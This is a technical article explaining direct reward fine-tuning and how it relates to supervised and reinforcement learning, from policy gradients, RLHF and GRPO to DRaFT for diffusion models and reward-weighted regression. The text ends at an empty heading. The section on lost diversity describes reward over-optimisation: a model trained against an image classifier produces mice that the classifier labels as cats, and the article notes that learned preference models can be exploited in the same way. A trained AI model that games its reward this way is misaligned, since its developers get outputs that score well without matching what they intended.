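# Direct reward fine-tuning and the boundary between reinforcement learning and supervised learning

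## How supervised and reinforcement learning train a model

Direct reward fine-tuning is a family of methods for adjusting a trained AI model so that its outputs score higher on some measure of quality, without using a classical reinforcement learning algorithm. This measure, called the reward, is a number that may come from people, from another model that predicts people's judgements, or from an automatic check such as a test that runs a piece of code. Some of these methods calculate how the reward changes with the model's parameters and adjust the parameters directly to increase it. Others use the reward to select or weight training examples, then train the model to imitate them. Developers use these methods to make language and image models more accurate, more helpful or less harmful. The methods borrow from both supervised learning, where a model imitates given examples, and reinforcement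 learning, where it tries different outputs and learns to repeat those that earned reward. This makes the boundary between the two hard to draw, and their standard procedures are also more similar than their names suggest.

### The model as a policy

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. The product of these token probabilities is the probability of the whole answer y, written π_θ(y|x), where θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training changes. Reinforcement learning researchers call a rule for choosing actions a policy, and the term also applies to a language model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the finished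 answer as the trajectory.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and the model gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A is wrong and gets reward 0, while B and C are right and get reward 1. The model's parameters are three logits, unbounded scores z that the softmax function turns into probabilities: π(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The expected reward is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

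### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from a dataset of prompts paired with answers worth imitating, and lowers the loss

L_SFT(θ) = −E[log π_θ(y|x)], with (x, y) drawn from the dataset.

The gradient of the supervised fine-tuning loss, the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter, is −E[∇ log π_θ(y|x)]. Each training step moves the parameters against this gradient, in the direction that makes the dataset's answers more probable. Pretraining on web text uses the same loss. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), fine-tuning differs in its data and in details such as masking, where developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict users' questions.

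In the toy case, suppose the dataset's answer is B. With softmax probabilities, the slope of log π(B) on each logit is 1 minus the probability for B itself and minus the probability for the others, which gives (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) for A, B and C. Training therefore raises B and lowers both A and C, even though C would have been just as good, because the loss doesn't include that information.

### Expected reward and the policy gradient

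Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward of the model's own answers:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)], with y drawn from π_θ(·|x).

Here the parameters determine which answers get sampled, and that makes the slope less obvious. For one prompt, J is the sum over all answers of π_θ(y|x) r(x, y). Differentiating gives the sum of r(x, y) ∇π_θ(y|x). The chain rule supplies the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, and putting it in turns the sum back into an average over the model's own samples:

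∇J(θ) = E[r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x)].

This is the policy gradient. To estimate it, one samples answers, scores them, and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its score. REINFORCE, the oldest algorithm of this kind, consists of little more than these steps.

For the three answers, we can calculate the expectation exactly. A contributes nothing because its reward is 0. B contributes 0.3 × (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) and C contributes 0.2 × (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8), so the total is (−0.25, 0.15, 0.10). A quicker way to find the slope on each logit is to multiply the answer's probability by its reward minus the average reward. For A, this gives 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25.

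Each term in that calculation is an SFT gradient multiplied by a number. For a fixed batch of ten sampled answers, five A, three B and two C, the policy-gradient estimate is exactly the SFT update on those ten answers with weight 0 on the A's and weight 1 on the B's and C's. Benhamou (2019) proved that the policy gradient method can be cast as supervised learning with rewards in place of the true labels. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote the two gradients in the same notation in *On the Generalization of SFT*. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a training system on this correspondence in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*. Their system uses one weighted likelihood loss for pretraining text, demonstrations and the model's own scored answers, and only the data and the weights differ.

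In a single update, supervised and reinforcement learning differ formally only in who supplied the samples and what set the weights. Over many updates, this difference leads to different results, even though the first step is identical. If training keeps reusing the ten fixed answers, the model settles at the proportions of right answers in the batch, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. If it draws a fresh batch after every step, B's logit rises faster than C's (0.15 against 0.10) because the model samples B more often. The next batch then contains still more B's, and B's share of the right answers climbs past 0.6, although the reward never favoured B over C.

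Benhamou still regards it as a fundamental difference that a decision can influence the next state in reinforcement learning but not in supervised learning. A language model's decisions have this influence within an answer, because each token it chooses becomes part of the text that the next token must follow. Its answer to one prompt usually does not affect which prompt comes next. In the standard set-up that Lambert describes, prompts come from a dataset, each answer is a complete episode, and the score applies to the whole answer.

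### When the policy gradient is needed

The derivation never differentiates the reward r, so r can come from a human rating, a proof checker or a program that cannot be differentiated. It does not differentiate the sampling step either. Tokens are discrete, so a small change to a logit either leaves the sampled token the same or switches it to a different one, and a gradient cannot pass from the score through the text to the parameters. Summing over every possible answer, as in the toy case, would avoid sampling, but a hundred-token answer from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible forms. When the output is continuous and the reward is a neural network, a gradient can pass directly from the score back to the parameters.

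A handful of samples gives a noisy estimate of the average, particularly when most rewards are 0. The usual way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline b from the reward, so that the weight becomes r − b. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to one, which makes the average of ∇log π over the model's own samples zero. With b = 0.5, the toy weights become −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B and C, and the exact gradient is again (−0.25, 0.15, 0.10). Wrong answers now have negative weight, so updates on them directly lower their probability, which ordinary SFT does not do.

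### On-policy and offline data

Data sampled from the current model during training is on-policy, and a dataset collected before training began is offline. Zhao and colleagues point out that these terms belong to separate distinctions. Whether data is on-policy or off-policy depends on which model produced the answers, while online and offline refer to whether new data is still being collected. For example, if a run is still collecting data, answers saved from last week's version of the model are off-policy but not an offline dataset.

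The source of the answers limits what training can achieve. If the toy model gave C a probability of 0.0001, it would produce C about once in ten thousand tries, so the policy gradient would rarely reinforce it. A single demonstration of C would immediately begin to raise that probability. But a fixed set of demonstrations gives the model no information about the mistakes it makes when generating text on its own.

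The policy-gradient derivation assumes that every sample comes from the current policy, but waiting for such samples slows training considerably. Lambert reports that nearly all recent results on language models come from slightly stale data, generated by a slightly older version of the policy. Most systems in use are therefore nearly, but not exactly, on-policy, and a definition of reinforcement learning that required exact on-policy sampling would exclude much of what people call reinforcement learning.

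### RLHF, PPO and GRPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made these methods standard for chatbots. Developers first fine-tune a model on demonstrations. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and train a reward model on those people's preferences. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 instruction examples, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

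The reward model uses the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, in which a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Because only the difference between scores matters, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the collected pairs. This is ordinary supervised classification, so RLHF involves a good deal of supervised learning whichever optimiser it uses.

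The early systems used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for the last step. PPO replaces the raw reward with an advantage, an estimate of how much better an action was than the average from that point. A separate value model, typically about as large as the policy, estimates this average, called the baseline, for each token. PPO also takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that produced the samples, so PPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. Large ratios could cause excessively large updates, so PPO clips the ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a token with a positive advantage adds nothing further to the update once its probability has risen by 20%.

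*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which removes the value model. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and computes each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. For the batch of five A's, three B's and two C's, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each A gets an advantage of −1 and each right answer gets +1. The gradient on the logits is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which has the same direction as the plain policy gradient and is twice as large.

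The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 answers per question on about 144,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, which contains competition problems. The team made only one update per batch, so the probability ratio was still 1 when the gradient was taken, and the clipping used in PPO and GRPO had no effect. Apart from a penalty term, the update was therefore a likelihood gradient like the one in SFT, but taken on the model's own answers with positive and negative weights.

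GRPO became popular for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program computes the reward by checking a mathematical answer or running code, without a reward model of human preferences. The algorithms are the same as in RLHF apart from where the reward comes from.

### Two directions of KL divergence

The penalty term just mentioned measures how far the model has moved from where it started, usually with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)). The divergence is zero when the distributions p and q are equal and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so swapping p and q generally changes its value. When a model is meant to match a target distribution, researchers call KL(target‖model) the forward KL and KL(model‖target) the reverse KL.

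Suppose the target distribution never gives the wrong answer, with probabilities of 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The forward KL from the toy model is log 2, about 0.69, but the reverse KL is infinite because the model puts half its probability on A, which has zero probability under the target. If the model instead answers B every time, the reverse KL is 0.51, since B is an acceptable answer, but the forward KL is infinite because the model never gives C. In general, the forward KL is large when the model misses answers the target includes, and the reverse KL is large when the model gives answers the target excludes.

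The two directions of KL divergence also require different data, because forward KL averages over samples from the target and reverse KL averages over samples from the model. SFT minimizes forward KL to the data distribution, because, as Song and colleagues note, its loss differs from that KL only by a constant that training cannot affect.

### The optimum of penalised reward

RLHF typically maximises reward minus a KL penalty, measured against the reference model π_ref, the model as it was before this stage of training:

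J_KL(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), with y drawn from π.

The coefficient β sets how much reward it takes to justify a given amount of drift. This objective has an exact solution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a compact proof, and the steps are short. Both terms are averages over the model's samples, so they combine into −β E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))]. The expression under the fraction line is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one. Let Z(x) be its sum over all answers and define

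π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Substituting gives J_KL(π) = −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z(x). The last term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π*. So π* is the best policy, and maximising penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL to π*.

With β = 1 the toy answers get unnormalised weights 0.5, 0.3e and 0.2e, which sum to about 1.86. Dividing gives 0.27, 0.44 and 0.29. The model still gives the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, and under this objective that is optimal. A model that had eliminated A would have expected reward 1 but a KL penalty of 0.69, for a score of 0.31. Leaving the model untouched scores 0.5, and π* scores 0.62. Smaller values of β shift the balance:

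| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| towards 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.69 |

The ratio of B to C stays at three to two in every row. The optimum changes the odds between two answers only if their rewards differ. Otherwise, the odds are the same as in the reference model.

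Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and π* is the posterior. Subtracting one from each toy reward makes the likelihood a proper probability, with A's reward now −1 and the others 0. With β = 1, A then has probability e^(−1), about 0.37, of counting as a good answer, while B and C have probability 1. Conditioning the prior on "this answer is good" gives 0.27, 0.44 and 0.29 again. As β shrinks, A's probability of counting as good approaches zero.

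Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty works because of the divergence, not the reinforcement learning. Without the penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. They call this distribution collapse and argue that it would occur even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, since the objective does not reward variety. Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a forward KL divergence and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, obtains results comparable to those with the penalty.

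The mathematics is sound, but the first half of that argument applies to fewer training runs now. Lambert notes that KL penalties have become less common with the move to verifiable rewards, and that many reasoning models are trained without one. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that for some tasks one might care only about the single best output, and a mathematics problem is a plausible example. A model trained without the penalty is still restrained in other ways. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early at the same KL distance, and that PPO's objective has its own step-by-step restraint. The Bayesian account describes the model that penalised training would produce if it ran to completion, but real runs often stop well before then. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account does not yet explain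 the regularities seen during training, such as reward growing roughly with the square root of the KL distance.

The paper's more lasting contribution is to separate choosing a target distribution from finding a way to approximate it. Policy gradients are only one way to approximate the target π*. One could also generate answers from the reference model, keep each with a probability that depends on its reward so that the remaining answers are samples from π*, and run plain SFT on them. That would minimise the forward KL to the same target. With three free logits, both methods reach the same probabilities of 0.27, 0.44 and 0.29. A real network may be unable to represent π* exactly, in which case minimising forward KL and minimising reverse KL can give different approximations.

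## Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT): gradients through the reward

Image generators usually meet both conditions for sending a gradient straight from the reward to the parameters, because their outputs are continuous and many image rewards are neural networks. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained an image model this way in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* and named the method Direct Reward Fine-Tuning, or DRaFT.

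### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. In training, developers add random noise to real images and teach a network to predict the noise. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise x_T. At each step t the network takes the noisy image x_t and the text prompt c and predicts the noise, ε_θ(x_t, c, t). Subtracting that prediction gives an estimate of the finished image:

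x̂₀ = (x_t − σ_t ε_θ(x_t, c, t)) / α_t,

where α_t and σ_t are fixed numbers that set how much image and how much noise x_t contains. Early estimates are blurry, so the sampler does not stop there. It mixes x̂₀ with a slightly smaller amount of the predicted noise to get x_{t−1}, and repeats until it reaches x₀. Clark and colleagues used 50 steps and a sampler (DDIM) whose only random draw is the starting noise. The image is then a fixed, differentiable function of the parameters, the prompt and x_T.

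### Sending the reward's gradient back

DRaFT maximises the expected reward of the model's own images:

J(θ) = E[r(sample(θ, c, x_T), c)].

The average is over prompts and starting noise, neither of which depends on θ. The gradient can therefore move inside the average, so ∇J is the mean of ∇_θ r(sample(θ, c, x_T), c), which has no log-probability term.

Differentiating through the reward can give a less noisy gradient estimate than the policy gradient, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let the output be y = θ + ε, where ε is standard normal, and let the reward be −(y − 3)². At θ = 0, the true slope of the expected reward is 6. Differentiating through the reward gives 6 − 2ε for each sample, which has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. The policy gradient with the average reward as its baseline also has a mean of 6, but its standard deviation is about 9, so it needs about 20 times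 as many samples for the same precision. The policy gradient uses only the reward of each output, whereas the direct gradient also uses the direction in which changing the output would raise the reward, which for an image has a component for every pixel.

In each training step, the trainer draws a prompt and starting noise, runs the full denoising chain and scores the image. Backpropagation computes how the score changes with each pixel, then works backwards through the denoising steps to find how the score changes with the weights. Finally, the trainer adjusts the weights to raise the score.

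Clark and colleagues use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to train only a small set of added weights. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that a layer computes Wx + BAx. After training, one can multiply BA by a number below 1 to weaken its effect, or add together adapters trained on different rewards.

### Memory and truncation

Backpropagation needs the network's internal values from the forward pass, which here runs a large network 50 times. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal et al., 2023) gives memory figures for its method, AlignProp. Ordinary training of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, takes about 20 GB of GPU memory for one image, so the whole chain would need about 1 TB. LoRA halves that. Gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the values and recomputes the rest during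 the backward pass, brings it down to 15 GB, but it roughly doubles the computation per step.

DRaFT-K saves computation by sending the gradient through only the last K denoising steps and treating the noisy image that enters them as a constant. With K = 1 (DRaFT-1), training differentiates through a single run of the network and needs no checkpointing. DRaFT-LV ("low variance") refines DRaFT-1. It makes several copies of the finished image, adds a little fresh noise to each, denoises each in one step, and sums the reward gradients. Using two copies made training about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1 for about 10% more computation.

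Two related methods differ mainly in which sampling steps they differentiate through. Xu and colleagues introduced ReFL in 2023 with the ImageReward reward model. ReFL stops sampling at a random late step, scores the estimate x̂₀ as if it were the finished image, and differentiates through that one prediction. AlignProp completes the image and differentiates through the last K sampling steps, drawing K at random between 0 and 50 for each update.

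Clark and colleagues compared the cuts on Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of images. Every trained model in the table optimised this score.

| Method | Mean HPSv2 score on test prompts |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, no fine-tuning | 0.270 |
| DRaFT-50 (the whole chain) | 0.303 |
| DRaFT-30 | 0.312 |
| DRaFT-10 | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-5 | 0.350 |
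| DRaFT-1 | 0.347 |
| ReFL | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.354 |

The model trained with the exact gradient did worst of the trained models. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient's size explodes as K grows, and that for K above 30 the gradient is almost at right angles to the one-step gradient. Clipping large gradients helped the model trained with the exact gradient, but it still did worse. One-step training still alters the whole image, because every denoising step uses the same weights. When they switched the adapters on for only the last few sampling steps, the images barely changed. The adapters had to be on for 10 to 20 steps to change the images substantially.

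Prabhudesai and colleagues agree that the full gradient is a problem, since it made their model produce the same image for every prompt within two epochs, but they propose a different fix. In their tests, the average reward was 2.91 with K = 1, 3.14 with K = 10 and 3.30 with random truncation. They argue that always truncating to a few late steps neglects the early steps, which determine what an image depicts, while the late steps determine its fine detail. The two teams used different training lengths and settings, and neither result shows that one value of K is best in general.

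### Speed and transfer

The natural comparison for DRaFT is Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization (DDPO), a policy-gradient method that Black and colleagues published in 2023. It treats each denoising step as an action and raises the probability of the steps that led to high-scoring images. One reward used to test both methods predicts how people would rate an image's beauty from 1 to 10. With 45 animal names as prompts, DDPO reached 7.4 on this reward after 50,000 reward evaluations. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximised it more than 200 times faster. Prabhudesai and colleagues measured a smaller advantage for AlignProp on a human-preference reward. AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach a score that DDPO reached in about 23 hours on the same four GPUs.

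Those ratios apply only when the reward has a useful gradient, whereas DDPO can use any score. Developers can sometimes meet the gradient requirement by rewriting a reward in differentiable form. Clark and colleagues did so for JPEG compression and trained one model to make images that compress well and another to make images that compress badly. They also used an object detector as the reward to remove people from pictures of a farmers' market.

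The learned changes carry over to new prompts. AlignProp's beauty score was 8.94 on the animals used in training and 8.71 on new animals, for which the original model scored 5.64. DRaFT-1 scored 0.333 on the HPSv2 test prompts after training on a different collection of prompts, keeping more than four-fifths of the gain it made when trained on the matching collection.

Transfer between rewards is much weaker. A DRaFT-1 model trained on PickScore, another model of human preferences, scored 0.288 on HPSv2, a gain less than a quarter as large as that from training on HPSv2 itself. Clark and colleagues call this transfer fairly good, but two models of human preference ought to agree more. Much of the improvement in the table may therefore be specific to HPSv2. Human ratings are better evidence, and Prabhudesai and colleagues collected 500 responses per comparison. People preferred AlignProp's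 image quality to DDPO's 82% of the time and to the original model's 79%. They judged AlignProp's images a better match to the text about 64% and 66% of the time, respectively.

### Lost diversity and exploited rewards

If training continues long enough, DRaFT's outputs converge on nearly the same high-scoring image. Korbak and colleagues predict this collapse for reward maximisation without a KL penalty, and here it happens quickly because the optimiser is efficient. Clark and colleagues tried randomly disabling up to 95% of the units in the reward network, but this did not prevent the collapse. Adding a bonus for differences between images in a batch increased variety but lowered the beauty score and made the images overly stylised.

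They also tested ways to limit over-optimisation, training on HPSv2 and evaluating on PickScore. Scaling down the adapters after training worked better than stopping early or adding a KL penalty. Some fine-tuned models still produced elaborate images when the prompt asked for a simple one, and over-optimising the reward for poor compression produced an octopus with more than eight arms.

One experiment deliberately exploited a standard image classifier. The prompt was for a mouse, and the reward was the log-probability that the classifier gave to "cat". The trained model produced animals that kept most of their mouse shape but had cat-like textures, and the classifier labelled them as cats. Training exploited the features the classifier relied on, which differ from those a person would use. A learned model of human preference can be exploited in the same way without the developer intending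 it.

### From backpropagation to regression targets

Later work tries to use the reward's gradient without the long backward pass. Adjoint Matching (Domingo-Enrich et al., 2025) starts from the KL-penalised objective, so it aims at the same optimum, π*. It generates an image, computes the reward's gradient there, and solves an equation backwards in time for the adjoint, which measures how a small change at each noisy stage would have altered the final score. It then trains the network to match targets built from the adjoint.

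Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning*, remove the backward equation as well. Their method, SERF, works on models that predict a velocity, the direction in which to move a noisy image, instead of the noise. It generates an image x with the current model and computes the reward gradient ∇R(x) once. It then makes noisy copies x̃ of the image at random noise levels t and minimises

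‖v_θ(x̃, t) − [v_ref(x̃, t) + ∇R(x)]‖²,

where v_ref is the reference model's velocity and R is the reward times a strength coefficient. The bracket is a fixed target, so each update is ordinary regression. The approximation lies in using the gradient at the finished image as though it applied unchanged to the noisy copy. Passaro and colleagues prove that the resulting direction is positively aligned with the true one under Gaussian assumptions, and they acknowledge that rescaling it cannot correct an error in its direction.

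In 2023, Clark and colleagues tried reusing one reward gradient for several re-noised copies and found it unstable. Similar reuse works in SERF, possibly because SERF's target includes the reference velocity, which limits how far each prediction should move.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the SERF team compared fine-tuning methods at about the same PickScore. The distance between the fine-tuned model's images and the original model's was 145 for SERF, 192 for Adjoint Matching and 221 for DRaFT-LV. Diversity was 0.095 for SERF, 0.059 for Adjoint Matching and 0.063 for DRaFT-LV, compared with 0.128 before fine-tuning. Adjoint Matching did better on ImageReward, which none of the methods had optimised, but needed roughly 13 times as much training time for a comparable improvement. SERF took about three GPU-hours.

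All of these models lost diversity, and Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, trace part of the problem to the usual KL penalty. In practice, this penalty is a squared difference between the new and old velocities, so it constrains the route from noise to image and controls the spread of finished images only indirectly. They add a term to each image's reward equal to the image's average distance from the model's other images for that prompt, minus its average distance from the original model's images. On a test of whether images contain the requested objects, with all models at a score of 0.96, this raised diversity from 0.174 to 0.196. A version that only rewards images for differing from one another reached 0.225, a 29% increase over 0.174, though the original model had 0.302 before fine-tuning. Like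 DiffusionNFT, the method trains on scored samples and never differentiates the reward, so it also works with rewards that have no gradient.

### Text and other discrete outputs

With text, the gradient stops where the model samples a token. A common workaround is the Gumbel-softmax, which *Judge the Judges* (2019) describes among ways to train text generators. Adding a particular kind of random noise to each token's log-probability and choosing the token with the largest result gives an exact sample from the model. Replacing that choice with a softmax gives a blend of tokens, such as 80% B and 10% each of A and C, that varies smoothly with the model's parameters. A reward model trained on real text may score such blends unreliably. The "straight-through" variant gives the reward model the sampled token and uses the blend only in the backward pass, but the gradient is then that of a slightly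 different function from the one that produced the score.

This has worked in speech synthesis, where in some systems a language model generates speech tokens and other networks turn them into sound. In *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025), a speech recogniser takes the tokens as input, and the reward is the log-probability it assigns to the text the system was supposed to speak. The gradient passes through the recogniser and a Gumbel-softmax into the language model. *CosyVoice 2* (2024) had already used the same technique, and *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (2024) applies it to models that design DNA and proteins.

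Several recent methods for text use reward gradients while generating an answer, without changing the model's weights. *∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) drafts a complete answer, adjusts the logits of its tokens by gradient steps on a reward model's score plus the language model's own log-likelihood, and resamples the next token. It keeps a changed token only if the answer that follows from it scores higher. With Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems rose from 43.8% to 71.0%. Most of that gain does not require gradients, since drawing eight answers and keeping the one the reward model scored highest gave 70.2%. Training with GRPO gave 70.8%. The gradient steps more clearly improved the quality of the candidates, since the procedure rejected 33% of them with the steps and 66% without.

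Wang and colleagues also prove that following these gradients with added noise would sample from the optimal policy of KL-penalised reinforcement learning if the models accepted continuous inputs in place of tokens. In practice, the language model and the reward model must share a vocabulary, and *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) warns that reward gradients for single tokens can be noisy or inconsistent in meaning. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) addresses the problem of blended tokens by shifting between blended and real tokens depending on the model's uncertainty.

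Optimising at generation time also requires extra computation for every output. Clark and colleagues tested a method that uses reward gradients to adjust an image's starting noise, and it made generation about 60 times slower. A DRaFT model runs at normal speed once trained.

### Reinforcement learning or not

Researchers do not agree on what to call these methods. Clark and colleagues present DRaFT as an alternative to reinforcement learning, which they say discards useful information when a gradient is available. Prabhudesai and colleagues describe image generation as a single-step decision problem, in which the whole image is the action, and call AlignProp a "pathwise gradient" algorithm. *CosyVoice 3* (2025) puts its speech version under the heading of reinforcement learning but says in the same passage that this version replaces the reinforcement learning training loop. *Explore the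 Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) calls that version a reinforcement learning algorithm.

DRaFT is reinforcement learning if that means maximising the expected reward of a model's own outputs. It samples fresh images from the current model at every step, so it is more strictly on-policy than most PPO runs. A definition that requires a policy gradient estimated from log-probabilities would exclude DRaFT, but it would also exclude deterministic policy gradient, an established reinforcement learning algorithm. Deterministic policy gradient trains a second network, the critic, to predict the eventual reward, and improves the policy by differentiating through the critic. DRaFT has the same structure, except that it can differentiate the real reward and so needs no critic. Clark and colleagues adapted deterministic policy gradient to image models and found that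 it beat full-chain DRaFT but not the truncated versions.

DRaFT resembles supervised learning just as closely. If the reward is −‖x₀ − y‖² for some known image y, DRaFT's update is regression towards y. An ordinary supervised loss is therefore a differentiable reward computed from a known right answer. With a preference model as the reward, the dataset contains prompts but no answers, and the gradient gives only a direction for improving the image the model has just made. SERF uses that gradient to construct an explicit target, so its inner loop is supervised regression even though the samples and the objective are those of reinforcement learning.

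DRaFT differs from a policy gradient most in how it finds better images. A policy gradient can reinforce only images the model has sampled, while DRaFT can move the model towards images it has never produced if the reward network's gradient points towards them. This makes DRaFT fast, but it also quickly leads the model to produce kinds of images that were rare in the reward network's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

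## Reward-weighted regression and the decision transformer

DRaFT needs a reward that can pass a gradient back to the model. Two older approaches, developed mostly for robots and games, need only the reward's value, so they also work with text, human ratings and pass-or-fail checks. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each training example's loss by a weight that grows with its reward. The decision transformer and similar methods give the model the reward as an extra input during training, then set that input to a high value when using the model. In both approaches, the training step is ordinary supervised learning.

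### Reward as the probability of success

Suppose that every answer either succeeds or fails, and that its reward, which must lie between 0 and 1, is its probability of success. Vlassis and Toussaint (2009) write this as p(R=1) = r in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning as Mixture Learning* and credit the idea to several earlier papers. A model's expected reward is then the probability that an answer it samples will succeed. Maximising it becomes a maximum-likelihood problem in which "success" is the observation and the sampled answer is the hidden variable.

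Expectation-maximisation (EM) is the standard tool for likelihood problems with hidden variables. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, used EM to explain an older learning rule, Hinton's relative payoff procedure. They gave conditions under which the rule always increases the average reward, even when a single step changes the parameters by a large amount. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, extended the approach to robot arms.

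For a single prompt, the expected reward is J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y). Take any probability distribution q over answers, and multiply and divide each term by q(y):

log J(π) = log Σ q(y) [π(y) r(y) / q(y)] ≥ Σ q(y) log [π(y) r(y) / q(y)].

The inequality is Jensen's. The logarithm is concave, so the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. EM raises the lower bound on the right-hand side, which we call F(q, π), in two steps.

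The E-step keeps the policy at its current value, π_old, and chooses the q that makes the bound as high as possible. The two sides are equal when π_old(y) r(y) / q(y) is the same for every answer, which gives

q(y) = π_old(y) r(y) / J(π_old).

This is Bayes' rule again, with the current policy as the prior and the reward as the likelihood of success. The M-step keeps q fixed and chooses a new policy π. The only part of F that depends on π is Σ q(y) log π(y), which equals E[r(y) log π(y)] / J(π_old) with y drawn from π_old. In practice, one samples answers from the current model, weights each by its reward, and runs supervised fine-tuning on them.

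Expected reward cannot fall, because

log J(π_new) ≥ F(q, π_new) ≥ F(q, π_old) = log J(π_old).

The first step is Jensen's inequality, the second holds because the M-step maximised F, and the equality holds because the E-step closed the gap.

### Working through the steps

Suppose the three answers A, B and C have rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as before. Multiplying each probability by its reward gives 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, which sum to the expected reward, 0.45. Dividing each product by 0.45 gives the new policy. Further rounds repeat the calculation with the updated probabilities.

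| | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| After 1 step | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| After 2 steps | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| After 3 steps | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The expected reward after one exact step is Σ π(y) r(y)² / J, or E[r²]/E[r], which here is 0.295/0.45. Since Var(r) = E[r²] − E[r]², the step raises the expected reward by Var(r)/E[r], which is zero only when every answer the model gives has the same reward. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves the equivalent result for tasks with many steps. It also proves that repeated updates converge to the best possible policy if every action starts with some probability and the policy can take any form, unrestricted by a neural network.

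At the old policy, the gradient of the weighted likelihood is E[r ∇log π], the policy gradient. Unlike a policy gradient method, reward-weighted regression keeps fitting the same batch until the weighted likelihood is as high as possible, and only then draws new samples. But the guarantee assumes exact averages. A small batch may not include a good answer, and an exact fit would then give that answer probability zero permanently. Vlassis and Toussaint saw a milder form of this with their own EM algorithm on a small test problem. With 50 sampled trajectories per iteration, it found the best policy in all five runs, but with ten it often settled on a worse one.

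Ordinary demonstrations fit the same scheme if matching a demonstration earns reward 1 and anything else earns 0. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses this to show that SFT maximises a lower bound on a reinforcement learning objective. The bound loosens as the model moves away from the distribution that produced the demonstrations.

### The scale of the reward

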